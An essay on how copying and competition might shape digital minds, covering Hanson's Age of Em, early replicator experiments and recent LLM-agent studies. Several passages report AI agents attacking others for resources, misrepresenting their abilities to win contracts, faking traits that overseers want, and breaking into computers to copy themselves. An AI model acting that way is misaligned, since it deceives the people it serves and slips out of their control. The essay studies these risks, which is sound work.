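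The estimate is based on a small model, but the conclusion would hold even if each mind needed 100 times as much compute. Meeting the median demand in 2035 would then take about 0.5 per cent of projected capacity instead of 0.005 per cent. At 10,000 times as much, it would take nearly half, and compute would become a real limit. Demand is the larger uncertainty. The high estimate for 2035 is about 80 times the median, and Shiller does not model a sudden change in the economy after AI learns to do most human work.

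The limit on demand also applies much better to some uses than to others. In Shiller's median estimate, virtual friends and other social products make up most of the population, and their number depends on how many people there are and how much time they have. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so one instance running around the clock could serve 28 people, and a million friendships would need only about 36,000 instances at once. Research, however, might use almost unlimited compute, and an employer's demand for workers does not stop when everybody has one. In Shiller's average across all scenarios, a few extreme ones dominate, and office workers and participants in simulations become the largest groups.

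The median guess among Caviola and Saad's respondents was that only 10 per cent of digital minds would exist mainly for social interaction with humans, though about a third expected a majority to. This share affects how far Malthusian conditions could go, because the number of human customers would limit a population of companions, while a population of workers could keep growing until another worker no longer earned its running costs.

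## Which workers get copied: selection in The Age of Em

In his 1994 article, Hanson expected that as pay fell, the people who still agreed to copy themselves would be capable, willing to work for little, and inclined to value life even when it was hard. Because copies inherit those values, the workforce would soon share the preferences of the people most willing to copy themselves. *The Age of Em* describes the society he thinks would follow. "Em" is his short word for an emulated brain, or upload.

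Lenders would speed up the change. An investor who pays for a copy's computer wants the money back, so the best borrower earns well and needs little. Suppose two lawyers each earn $4,510 a year and owe $4,000 of it for hardware. One is content to spend $200 on herself, which leaves $310 in reserve. The other wants to spend $600, which would leave her $90 short even in a normal year. Hanson thought investors would seek out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values".

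Employers care more about ability, and copying magnifies the effect of small differences in it. If a copy costs $4,000 a year to run, a lawyer who drafts 100 contracts a year costs $40 per contract, and one who drafts 105 costs about $38. If both were human, both would have plenty of work, because the better lawyer's hours are limited. If the better lawyer can be copied, her copies can do nearly all of the work.

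Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. That is about one in eight million people now alive, and he compares them to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. In an interview with Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he said the first uploads would come from occupations with many customers, such as law and software engineering, and that companies would soon prefer younger people who adapt more easily. The first scans would probably destroy the brain, so the earliest uploads would also have to be willing to give up their bodies.

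Hanson based his description of these workers on research into which traits correlate with productivity today. He predicted that uploads would be smart, conscientious and agreeable, that they would tend to be married, religious and early risers, and that they might work 12 hours a day. Correlations among ordinary employees are weak evidence about what one person selected from eight million would be like.

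### The best long-run return

Hanson claims that over many generations of copying, selection favours uploads whose values lead them to earn their lineage the highest long-term financial return on its investments. These investments include new skills and leisure as well as the copies themselves. Wealth matters because it buys copies, but Hanson did not predict that the clans that copy fastest or live most poorly would win.

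A clan can therefore fail by copying too little or too much. A clan that is reluctant to copy itself stays small, and its share of total wealth shrinks. A clan that copies itself because it enjoys its own company grows quickly at first. But if the wage falls to $3,800 a year, $200 less than the hardware for each copy costs, adding 100,000 copies loses the clan $20 million a year. It then has less money to replace its computers when they wear out. Hanson expected such clans to end up behind in both numbers and wealth.

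For the same reason, copies need not become as poor as possible. They give up what Hanson calls "frills", meaning consumption that does not contribute enough to long-run productivity, and keep the rest. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) quotes Hanson as saying that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores it at about 1 per cent a minute. On those figures, someone who works eight hours without stopping averages 76 per cent of full speed, while someone who rests for six minutes after each hour averages 88 per cent, even counting the breaks as lost time. A clan that abolished breaks would fall behind one that kept them, but a seventh minute of rest each hour would add nothing.

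Hanson thought the wish to have children would be the hardest value to change. Raising a child costs far more than copying an adult, and he expected that a new person's fresh outlook would rarely be worth the cost.

### Two clans, with and without a ceiling

To see how fast selection could work, suppose two clans, the Annas and the Beths, start with 1,000 copies each. Both put their savings into new copies, but the Beths spend more on leisure that does not pay for itself. The Annas double every month, which is Hanson's working estimate of how fast the whole economy of uploads doubles, and the Beths double every two months. After a year, there are about 4.1 million Annas and 64,000 Beths, so the Annas make up 98 per cent of the two clans' combined population.

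The Beths have lost only their share of the population. There are 64 times as many of them as before, and each has as much leisure as ever. That changes if hardware runs short. If the world has only 100,000 computers that can run an upload, for example, the two clans fill them after six and a half months, and the outcome then depends on who owns the computers.

If each clan owns the machines it uses and never sells them, each clan's share of the machines stays the same, but if the clans rent, each machine goes to the highest bidder. Suppose every copy earns $10 a day, and an Anna wants $1 of it for leisure while a Beth wants $3. An Anna can then offer up to $9 in rent and a Beth at most $7, so the Annas can outbid the Beths for every machine.

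| | Annas | Beths | Annas' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, after a year | 4,096,000 | 64,000 | 98% |
| Ceiling, clans own their machines | 90,500 | 9,500 | 90% |
| Ceiling, clans rent their machines | 100,000 | 0 | 100% |

A fixed ceiling on hardware can thus protect the less thrifty clan or wipe it out, just as humans in Korinek's model survive for as long as they keep their land. Such a ceiling is an extreme case, since factories can build more hardware, but rents rise in the same way whenever clans want to add copies faster than factories can build machines.

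### Copies that last an hour

Uploads also use hardware while they sleep or take holidays, and copying can avoid most of this use. In Hanson's *Introduction* (2016) to the book, an upload often splits off a "spur", a copy who does a task lasting a few hours and then ends, and most uploads at any moment are spurs. An upload who works 12 hours out of every 24 needs two hours of computer time for each hour of work, and one who works eight needs three. A spur who works for her whole existence needs only one, which fits Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. But whatever a spur learns is lost when she ends.

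Slate Star Codex illustrates this with a surgeon whose employer saves a copy of her after one good night's sleep. The employer starts a copy from that state, deletes it when it tires, and starts another from the same state, so the surgeon never has to sleep again. This works for unrelated operations, but not for a lawyer who must follow a case for months.

Whether people would agree to this depends on what they think deletion is. In 1994, Hanson compared it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, because the copy loses only her experiences since she split off, and others carry on with the same character and earlier memories. In The Age of Em, an upload deciding whether to end a spur asks herself, "Do I want to remember this?"

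One weakness of the comparison is that someone who forgets a party wakes up the next day with a gap in her memory, while a deleted spur never wakes up, though somebody almost identical does. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Shulman cites a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers leaned towards saying the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying she dies. He points out that the survey asked about a person's successor, not about a sibling copied from the same original, which is how a spur is related to the copies who outlive her.

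Hanson's prediction requires only that some capable people believe the comparison, because selection would spread their relaxed view of deletion even if it were false. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to launch and has a one in ten chance of winning a contract worth $20,000. A copy who fails runs out of money and loses her computer. A clan that launches 100 such copies spends $100,000 and can expect to earn $200,000. A clan that regards the 90 expected failures as 90 deaths will refuse, and will grow more slowly.

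A spur could also retire to a much slower speed instead of ending. Hanson assumes the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to her speed. If a year at human speed costs $4,000, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs $4, during which she experiences about nine hours.

### Clans that act as one organism

Shulman argued in his 2010 paper that a clan whose members accept deletion could behave like a single organism, as an ant colony does, and he called such a clan a superorganism. It could save the state of its best worker when she is freshest, run a copy from that state for each short task, and then delete the copy. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on any task shorter than an hour.

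Larger gains might come from education. A clan could teach 1,000 copies by different methods, use the one who learned best as the model for the next 1,000, and delete the other 999 to free their computers. Copies who cared mainly about themselves would rather escape than be deleted. Since experience can change a copy's loyalties, members could also agree to end before their loyalties drifted. The clan could then trust them to limit their numbers and keep the price of their work up without help from the courts.

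Members could have different reasons for accepting deletion. Some might think of the other copies as themselves. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for her country, knowing that the remaining copies will take up their projects. Shulman adds that even an upload who cared only about her own future selves would want them to care about one another. If she splits into two copies and values both equally, the best outcome by her own values is one in which each copy also values both equally.

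At subsistence wages, a modest lead in productivity would let a superorganism outbid others for hardware, so Shulman expected superorganisms to make up most of an unregulated population of uploads. They would also be more dangerous in war. A society of ordinary individuals would not launch an attack if retaliation would kill nine-tenths of them, but a superorganism could regard those losses as routine if it could soon replace them using captured hardware.

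In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agreed that cooperation would bring large gains, but he thought property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of them. Before making a copy, an upload would agree on the resources the copy starts with and accept that her life ends when she can no longer pay for it. He pointed out that farmers long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough food. He also argued that small groups, such as families and firms, share values far better than nations do. A clan that relies on brief copies of one central member may innovate less, because it may have no easy way to merge what many copies have learned at different jobs into one mind.

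How far Hanson and Shulman are each right probably depends on the kind of work. If tasks are short and similar, a clan loses little by deleting copies, and Shulman's argument is strong. If a worker must get to know particular customers or machines, she has to live long enough to learn them, which also gives her time to grow apart from the other copies. Hanson's contracts would also need enforcement, as would a clan's rules against undercutting.

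### Would the copies be robot-like?

Hanson often infers how uploads would behave from how people usually behave in the same situation. Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib that this conflicts with Hanson's claim that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan expected them to pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life who serve their employers without complaint. The behaviour of ordinary people would then be weak evidence of how the copies would behave.

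Caplan's main reason is that docility saves money. In a 2016 post on Econlib, he noted that the owner of a docile slave need not spend anything on scaring her into compliance. Copying would also make threats more effective against anyone who did resist. Past slave owners did not know exactly how much each person could do, so a high quota led them to punish many who were already doing their best. The owner of an upload, he wrote, could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and demand as much from all the others.

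Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and that threats of pain do not motivate them. He thought threats were useful only for the most routine physical labour. He added that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. Caplan replied on Econlib that research on motivation mostly covers workers who can quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who quickly built a bomb under threat of execution. Hanson later reviewed the research on slavery and conceded in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* that slaves on plantations plausibly produced more when owners threatened them with pain.

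In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan checked five randomly chosen pages from half of *The Age of Em* and judged them about 80 per cent wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson rescored Caplan's comments and got 63 per cent, or 31 per cent without the objections that assume robot-like copies. On Hanson's count, that assumption accounts for about half of the disagreement, though the sample is tiny and each man was scoring his own argument.

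Caplan seems right about the method, and Hanson partly concedes the point by turning from ordinary people to exceptional ones. Today's most productive people are rarely docile, but owners need only a few who are. Suppose one person in a million is able enough and one in 1,000 is docile enough. If the traits are unrelated, about eight living people have both, and their copies could fill a whole trade. So Hanson's argument works only if docility reduces ability. It probably does in jobs where a worker must question instructions, but perhaps not in many others.

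Hanson expects uploads to be more docile than people are now. He told Fitch that humans have domesticated themselves, that schools and large organizations already reward conformity, and that the trend would plausibly continue among uploads. The remaining disagreement is about how far it would go, which depends partly on whether the law lets uploads own themselves. An upload who owns herself needs thrift and energy to prosper, but nobody selects her for obedience to an owner.

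Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* raises a difficulty for Caplan's starting point. If the first scans are destructive, either the first people scanned must be volunteers who expect decent treatment, or somebody must kill them against their will. Owners might also find supervision hard. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post on Econlib, observed that typical uploads run about 1,000 times faster than a human, so a human who checked on his workers once a day would see them only once every few years of their time.

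The speed of uploads also gives humans a reason to care how docile uploads are. Caplan calculated on Econlib that if each generation of human-like uploads had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over one calendar year would be about 40 per cent, because so many generations would pass. He therefore found robot-like copies reassuring.

### Are lives at subsistence worth living?

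Hanson ends the summary in his introduction with the line "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." Their wages barely cover their hardware, but they need not suffer hunger, illness or grime. They spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, and most remember agreeing to the purpose they exist for. Hanson also argues that the scenario does well if we count how many creatures find their lives worth living. In 1994 he compared an upload who makes many poorer copies with parents who choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

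Hanson also pointed out that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replied on Econlib that no middle-class parent would feel better about a child's future poverty after hearing this. In another Econlib post, he wrote that if uploads are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". He doubts that they would be conscious, so he thinks the scenario would be excellent for humans.

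Selection favours people who approve of life as an upload. If only those who would rather live at subsistence than not exist agree to be copied, a survey of the copies will find that most are glad to be alive. They may be right about their own lives, but their approval is weak evidence of how most of us would find such lives.

Uploads' memories could also mislead them. Slate Star Codex describes an upload who goes on holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes 1,000 copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but 99.9 per cent of the uploads running at any moment are at work. Hanson's remark that most uploads remember much recent leisure could therefore be true even if almost all of them were working.

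Alexander also expects the leisure to disappear. Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes a passage in which he imagines employers suppressing uploads' sexual desire and giving them stimulants until they never want to think about anything except the task in front of them. He calls these uploads "cogs" and is not sure what it would mean for them to be conscious.

Hanson replied that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist, is the sort of person an economy of uploads would want to copy, more or less as he is. He argued that breaks improve work, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form the relationships they need to succeed. But he offered no long-term assurances and agreed that it is reasonable to worry about what would be lost. His scenario also assumes that engineers can make only small changes to an emulated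 brain. If they learned to make larger ones, love and daydreaming would last only until somebody found a cheaper way to get the same work done.

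## What copying under pressure did to RNA, computer programs and AI agents

Alexander worries that employers would strip uploads of everything that does not help them work. Nobody can test this on uploads, but biologists and computer scientists have run experiments in which simpler things copied themselves and competed. The earliest experiments used RNA, a chain molecule that carries the genes of some viruses.

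### A virus that lost its genes

Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature, its RNA must carry genes for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA, but in a test tube researchers could supply the enzyme ready-made. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman asked what would happen to the RNA if it were selected only for how fast it multiplied.

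They put a little of the virus's RNA into a tube with the enzyme and RNA's four building blocks, and let it copy for 20 minutes. Then they moved about a twelfth of the mixture into a fresh tube, so the molecules that had made the most copies made up most of the RNA that started the next tube. They did this 74 times and shortened the interval in steps to five minutes, so slow molecules passed on few copies.

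After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce working viruses. By the 74th, it had lost 83 per cent of its length. The enzyme now made RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because each molecule was only 17 per cent as long, it made new molecules about 15 times as fast (2.6 ÷ 0.17). The enzyme could not copy random fragments of the original at all, so the loss was not random. According to a later review, *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the site that the enzyme recognises.

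Competition between replicating RNA molecules doesn't always make them shorter. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, reported that the first experiment's product had kept 550 of the original 3,600 units. In a second set of experiments, they supplied only a hundredth of the usual amount of one building block. After 40 transfers, they had a variant that under these conditions doubled in 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 minutes for a variant from tubes with plentiful supplies. The new variant was no shorter and contained no less of the scarce building block.

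In another series, the researchers added a drug that slows copying. With the drug present, the resulting variant doubled in 2.0 minutes and its parent in 4.1 minutes. Without it, the two were equally fast. The first experiment favoured short molecules because it selected only for copying speed in a tube full of supplies, while other conditions favoured other traits.

### Parasites in a computer's memory

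Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, set up a similar competition inside a computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes the system, called Tierra, which he started with one handwritten program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The programs shared a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Memory served as their territory and processor time as their energy. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs to make room. Random errors occasionally changed the programs' instructions.

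Ray ran his programs on a simulated computer, partly because programs that evolved on a real one might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. Almost any change breaks ordinary machine code, so he designed a language of 32 instructions in which altered programs were more likely to work.

In *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (1994), Ray reported a run in which the programs shrank from 80 instructions to 22 overnight, over 1,500 generations, in an environment that favoured small sizes. The original program had room to shrink because 48 of its 80 instructions only marked places in the code, so that the program could find its own beginning and end (Ray, 1995).

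| Program | Instructions | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's original | 80 | Ancestor of all the others |
| Best-known parasite | 45 | Ran its neighbours' copying code |
| Smallest program able to copy itself unaided | 22 | Reproduced almost six times as fast as the original |
| Largest program | More than 23,000 | Died out quickly |

A program could write only in its own block of memory, but it could run code in another program's block. The parasite had lost its copying routine and used its neighbours' instead, so it was shorter and quicker to copy than they were. Programs then appeared that were immune to parasites, followed by hyper-parasites, which took processor time from the parasites. Later still, programs appeared that could reproduce only in groups, along with cheats that exploited the groups. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that the innovation had surprised him.

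In both experiments, whatever did not help with copying tended to disappear, including abilities that something else supplied. The RNA did not need a gene for an enzyme that Spiegelman's laboratory provided, and the parasite in Tierra did not need a copying routine while its hosts had one. In Tierra, competitors were also part of one another's environment, so new abilities could become useful as the population changed. But the new abilities were all ways of getting processor time or keeping others from taking it. Tierra gives us reason to expect variety among things that copy themselves, but not to expect that humans would value any of it.

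### Language-model agents that need energy

Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments with AI agents. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid with scattered sources of energy. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and an agent that ran out died. An agent could use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt included these rules and the options of sharing energy or killing a neighbour to take its energy, but no goal.

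When energy was plentiful, agents built on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. The researchers ran this test only on that small model because a growing population of larger ones would have cost too much to run, so the number of copies still depended on what someone was willing to pay.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and agents built on two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half of theirs. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shared their energy in 83 per cent of trials, while GPT-4.1 agents neither attacked nor shared. The samples were tiny, and the reported averages fit six trials per model, in which case 83 per cent would be five out of six.

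Masumori and Ikegami seem to go too far in taking the results as evidence that the models absorbed genuine survival instincts from human writing. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in one trial out of six. A behaviour that depends so much on one sentence may have more to do with how the model interprets the scene than with a lasting wish to survive. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without that sentence, so framing does not explain everything.

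Every agent in these tests started from the same prompt, and offspring ran the same model as their parents, so the experiment shows how existing models behave when resources run short, not which traits would spread. Other designs add inheritance. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents live for at most 100 steps on a similar grid, and each offspring inherits its parent's personality scores, with an even chance of a small random change to each score. A personality that helps agents find energy and reproduce can then become more common.

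### Agents that need to earn money

The clearest test of selection so far is a simulated market for arithmetic. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues ran populations of 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, each agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

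An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the same model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a replacement. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model about the payment rules, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. A third population had no payments, and the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents each round.

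The researchers ran each version ten times. At the start, the average agent was right about 37 per cent of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per answer.

| In the last round | Fines for wrong answers | Charges for tokens | No payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Share of agents from the largest family | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Charging for tokens made the answers much worse, even though agents earned no more for a wrong answer than for a right one. Claude does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps, so prompts that saved money by keeping it from doing so also made it less accurate. Successful prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from one founder.

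In the population without payments, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though the change was not statistically significant over ten runs. Claude tended to write more careful prompts in the rewriting step, which may explain some of the improvement in the market with fines. That tendency cannot explain the collapse in the other market, which went in the opposite direction.

The experiment has a fixed population and a customer who pays for every answer without checking any. Real customers would leave a service that was wrong nine times out of ten, but many can check only some of the work they buy. Suppose that a market charges for tokens and also fines any wrong answer it catches. On the final averages, careful agents write 283 more tokens per answer than silent ones and are wrong 84 percentage points less often. They do better only if the average fine per wrong answer, caught or not, is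 more than 283 ÷ 0.84, or about 337 units. With a fine of 500, customers would have to check about two in three answers. With a fine of 5,000, they would have to check about one in fifteen. This problem is much smaller for software that can be tested than for advice whose quality becomes clear years later, if ever.

Selection can also work against a group as a whole. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which players at a table contribute to a common pot and risk losing what they keep if the pot falls short of a target. For example, suppose four players have 10 units each and need a total of 20. If three contribute 6 and the fourth contributes 2, the fourth keeps 8 and the others keep 4 each. Selection within that table favours the player who contributed least, although four players who each contributed 2 would raise only 8 units and could lose everything.

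The researchers found this pattern with real models. When the population was a single table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least, and tables then reached the target less often than they did with models picked at random. With as few as seven or eight agents in the population, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite won instead if the risk of loss was moderate or high. The result also changed under weaker selection, or when the researchers removed one competing model. Which model spreads can therefore depend on the size of the population it competes in, as well as on the model itself.

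In other studies, agents changed without any selection among them. In an experiment by Ying and others, cited by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after each round. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Competition does not always make agents worse. In an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, the more successful half of each generation survived and passed on advice. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more cooperative over ten generations and earned more, while agents built on GPT-4o grew less cooperative.

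### What can change when copies are exact

RNA and Tierra's programs changed because copying sometimes introduced errors. Copying an AI model's file normally introduces none, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a model that multiplies only this way cannot evolve.

To get evolution, Hintze had to build models that make mistakes. Each tiny model writes out a 1,791-character program from memory, and running that program trains a new model to write out the same program. Each wrong character is a mutation. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring programs were exact, and every mistake in the others was fatal. Hintze then added comments, notes that the computer ignores. One harmless spelling mistake in a comment survived, and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited it.

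In further experiments, selection improved such models but also lowered their mutation rates, because most mutations do harm. A model that copies its own file can reduce its mutations to zero, which no organism can do. So if an upload or an AI had human-like values, copying errors would not wear them away, however many copies there were. Its clan could still lose out to a clan with different values, as the Beths did to the Annas.

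Selection among AI workers therefore acts on differences that people introduce. Developers release new models, customers write different prompts, and both adapt existing models with extra training. Because people design most of these changes, an improvement that might have taken RNA dozens of transfers to evolve can arrive in one step. Prompts can also change far more often than models do, so the process in Pilgrim's market could run quickly inside a company that keeps whichever set-up costs least.

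AI workers also differ from Spiegelman's RNA in having customers. His enzyme copied any RNA with the right recognition site, whatever else the molecule had lost. An AI worker keeps running only while somebody pays for it, so traits that customers notice and want have some protection. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates selection by customers. In the simulation, 512 people each choose a model and a general attitude for their AI assistant, and they copy the choices of more successful people over 2,000 generations. Customers who copy whatever makes other customers rich may spread assistants that gain at the expense of outsiders, who have no say in the choice.

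Customers would matter less if AI systems designed their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds that, in this case, a program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do as well as how fast it copies itself. Suppose one program doubles its numbers every round. Another doesn't grow for three rounds while it designs a better successor, which then triples its numbers every round. After eight rounds there are 256 copies of the first program and 243 of the successor, but a round later the successor leads by 729 to 512. A trait that looks wasteful at first can spread if it leads to better designs, as long as the program survives until then.

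### Would selection make AI selfish?

The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day rule over people. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the idea more precise in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the best-known argument that selection among AIs will end badly. He argued that AI systems would meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, and that selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves mainly between relatives, or between partners who can return a favour, and Hendrycks doubted that AIs much more capable than humans would treat us as either.

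*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Dan Hendrycks wrote with two co-authors, calls a trait "selfish" if it increases AI's influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder for humans to understand. Nobody has to intend this result, so the argument can work even if the AI does not care about itself or wish to survive.

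In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because domesticated animals meet them too. They argue that what matters is who controls reproduction, and so far humans decide which AI systems to build and release. They also note that developers borrow ideas from one another and replace whole designs at once, whereas animals were shaped more by a slow build-up of small inherited changes. They admit that control over breeding does not guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to fight.

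*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI the opposite of selfish and, if anything, too eager to please. GPT-4o's flattery fits that account. But on Hendrycks's definition, an AI that pleases its users can still be selfish if their affection makes it hard for the developer to withdraw the model.

An intelligent system might also work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to fake them must already be selfish, so selection has not explained where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's account of its origin, but if training produces a few deceptive systems for some other reason, selection by people who see only good behaviour will not remove them.

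Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who study evolution and AI, make a similar case in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems multiply and compete in the open. When Boudry objected that they had overstated how close the second scenario is, they answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because tests of a system's behaviour can miss rare disasters. For example, a fault that appears once in a million tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of showing up in 10,000 tests. If customers then give the system 100 million tasks, the fault will appear about 100 times.

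Pilgrim's market was a breeder scenario, because the researchers set the rules for which agents to copy. It supports a narrower worry than Hendrycks's. Charging for tokens produced agents that were cheap to run and useless, but showed no sign of seeking power. The result shows how easily selection removes a quality that nobody pays for, even if everyone involved would have said they wanted it.

Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI agents broke into other computers and copied themselves there. By Hintze's reasoning, agents that escaped this way would multiply without evolving as long as the copies stayed identical. They could start to evolve if each agent trained its copies further on material that it passed on with changes. Hintze lists this as a possible mode of reproduction but did not test it, and it would require one training run per copy. Because evolution would depend on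 this further training, a check on the model alone could miss the danger. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. The escaped copies would also need chips and electricity, which they would have to buy or steal. Hintze expects that a current large model spreading in secret would be easy to detect because it needs so much of both.

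## Bostrom's two scenarios in which human-like values disappear

Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes because it could multiply without them. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways in which competition could similarly strip minds of things that humans value. In one, no conscious beings remain, and in the other, conscious workers remain but love, play and art disappear. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from a Greek word for flourishing, for beings that are conscious and pursue some interests for their own sake.

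Bostrom uses these scenarios to challenge what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, that evolution has produced ever better forms of life and will therefore keep doing so. He doesn't predict either outcome. He argues that past progress is weak evidence for the Panglossian view, because anyone who can think about the question must live where things went well. If life had died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it arose, people on the remaining planet would still look back on a long record of success.

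### Selling off a mind in parts

In the first scenario, uploads copy themselves, and engineers then learn to isolate abilities such as arithmetic or language and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. An upload soon finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to maintain her own, then a language module, and finally one that makes her personal decisions. Bostrom compares uploads who keep doing these things themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. These uploads may enjoy it, but it costs more, and over time cheaper competitors replace them.

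Suppose an upload's mind consists of ten abilities that each use $400 of hardware a year, and that a shared module can do the work of each one for $300 because it is never idle. Replacing the first ability saves $100 a year. Once every competitor has replaced all ten, the wage can fall to about $3,000 a year, and an upload who has kept her whole mind is $1,000 short of what her hardware costs. If an upload replaces her abilities one at a time, no single replacement looks like a death, and it may be impossible to say which one ended her consciousness.

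Outsourcing by uploads works only if a mind's abilities can be separated and standard parts work together about as well as parts that developed in the same brain. Bostrom admits that they might not, because a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit whatever directs them. Human-sized minds would then remain the most efficient. But he sees no reason to be confident of this, since human minds evolved under the limits of nerve cells, which cannot copy a skill from one head to another. He also cites economists' work on why firms exist, which holds that firms do a job themselves when finding and checking a supplier would cost more than it saves. Uploads would presumably stop outsourcing at some point too, though what remained might not resemble a person.

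Bostrom also assumes that the resulting structures are not conscious. He compares them to companies and nations, which few of us think are conscious even though the people in them are. He thinks that running a mind on silicon makes no moral difference, but that this rich and advanced world would be worthless because nobody would be there to enjoy it. In his later book *Superintelligence* he called it "a Disneyland with no children". Scott Alexander took up the phrase in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), where he speculated that patterns in such an economy might learn to copy themselves, evolve and become conscious. He warned readers that the post ended in "total crackpottery".

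Finally, uploads would have to accept the change. If consciousness ended at one recognizable step, an upload who valued her own experience would have a selfish reason to refuse that step, however much hardware it saved. This protection is weaker if the change happens in small steps, and it disappears if somebody else owns the upload and decides for her.

### All work and no fun

The second scenario concerns the tastes evolution gave humans for jokes, games, art, sex, friendship and sport. These tastes once helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom asks why we should expect them to remain useful. He suggests that the most successful workers of the future may do nothing but repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This scenario does not depend on modules or a theory of consciousness.

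An inclination to play will disappear in this way only if it uses more resources than it brings in, and if copies differ in that inclination and pass it on. Hanson's clans lose their "frills" in the same way, but he and Bostrom disagree about how much of human life is a frill.

Bostrom's general reason for doubting that present values will last is that human nature is in evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires do not maximize our number of descendants under present conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. Bostrom cites a study of Western women in which those with a university education had 35 per cent lower reproductive success than those with less than seven years of schooling. He thinks that if technology and society stood still for long enough, people would probably evolve a direct desire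 for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control, unless cultures that favour large families spread first.

Copying digital minds would let selection catch up much sooner, and expanding into space would not relieve the pressure for long. Between years 10 and 20, a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows eightfold in volume, while a population that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold.

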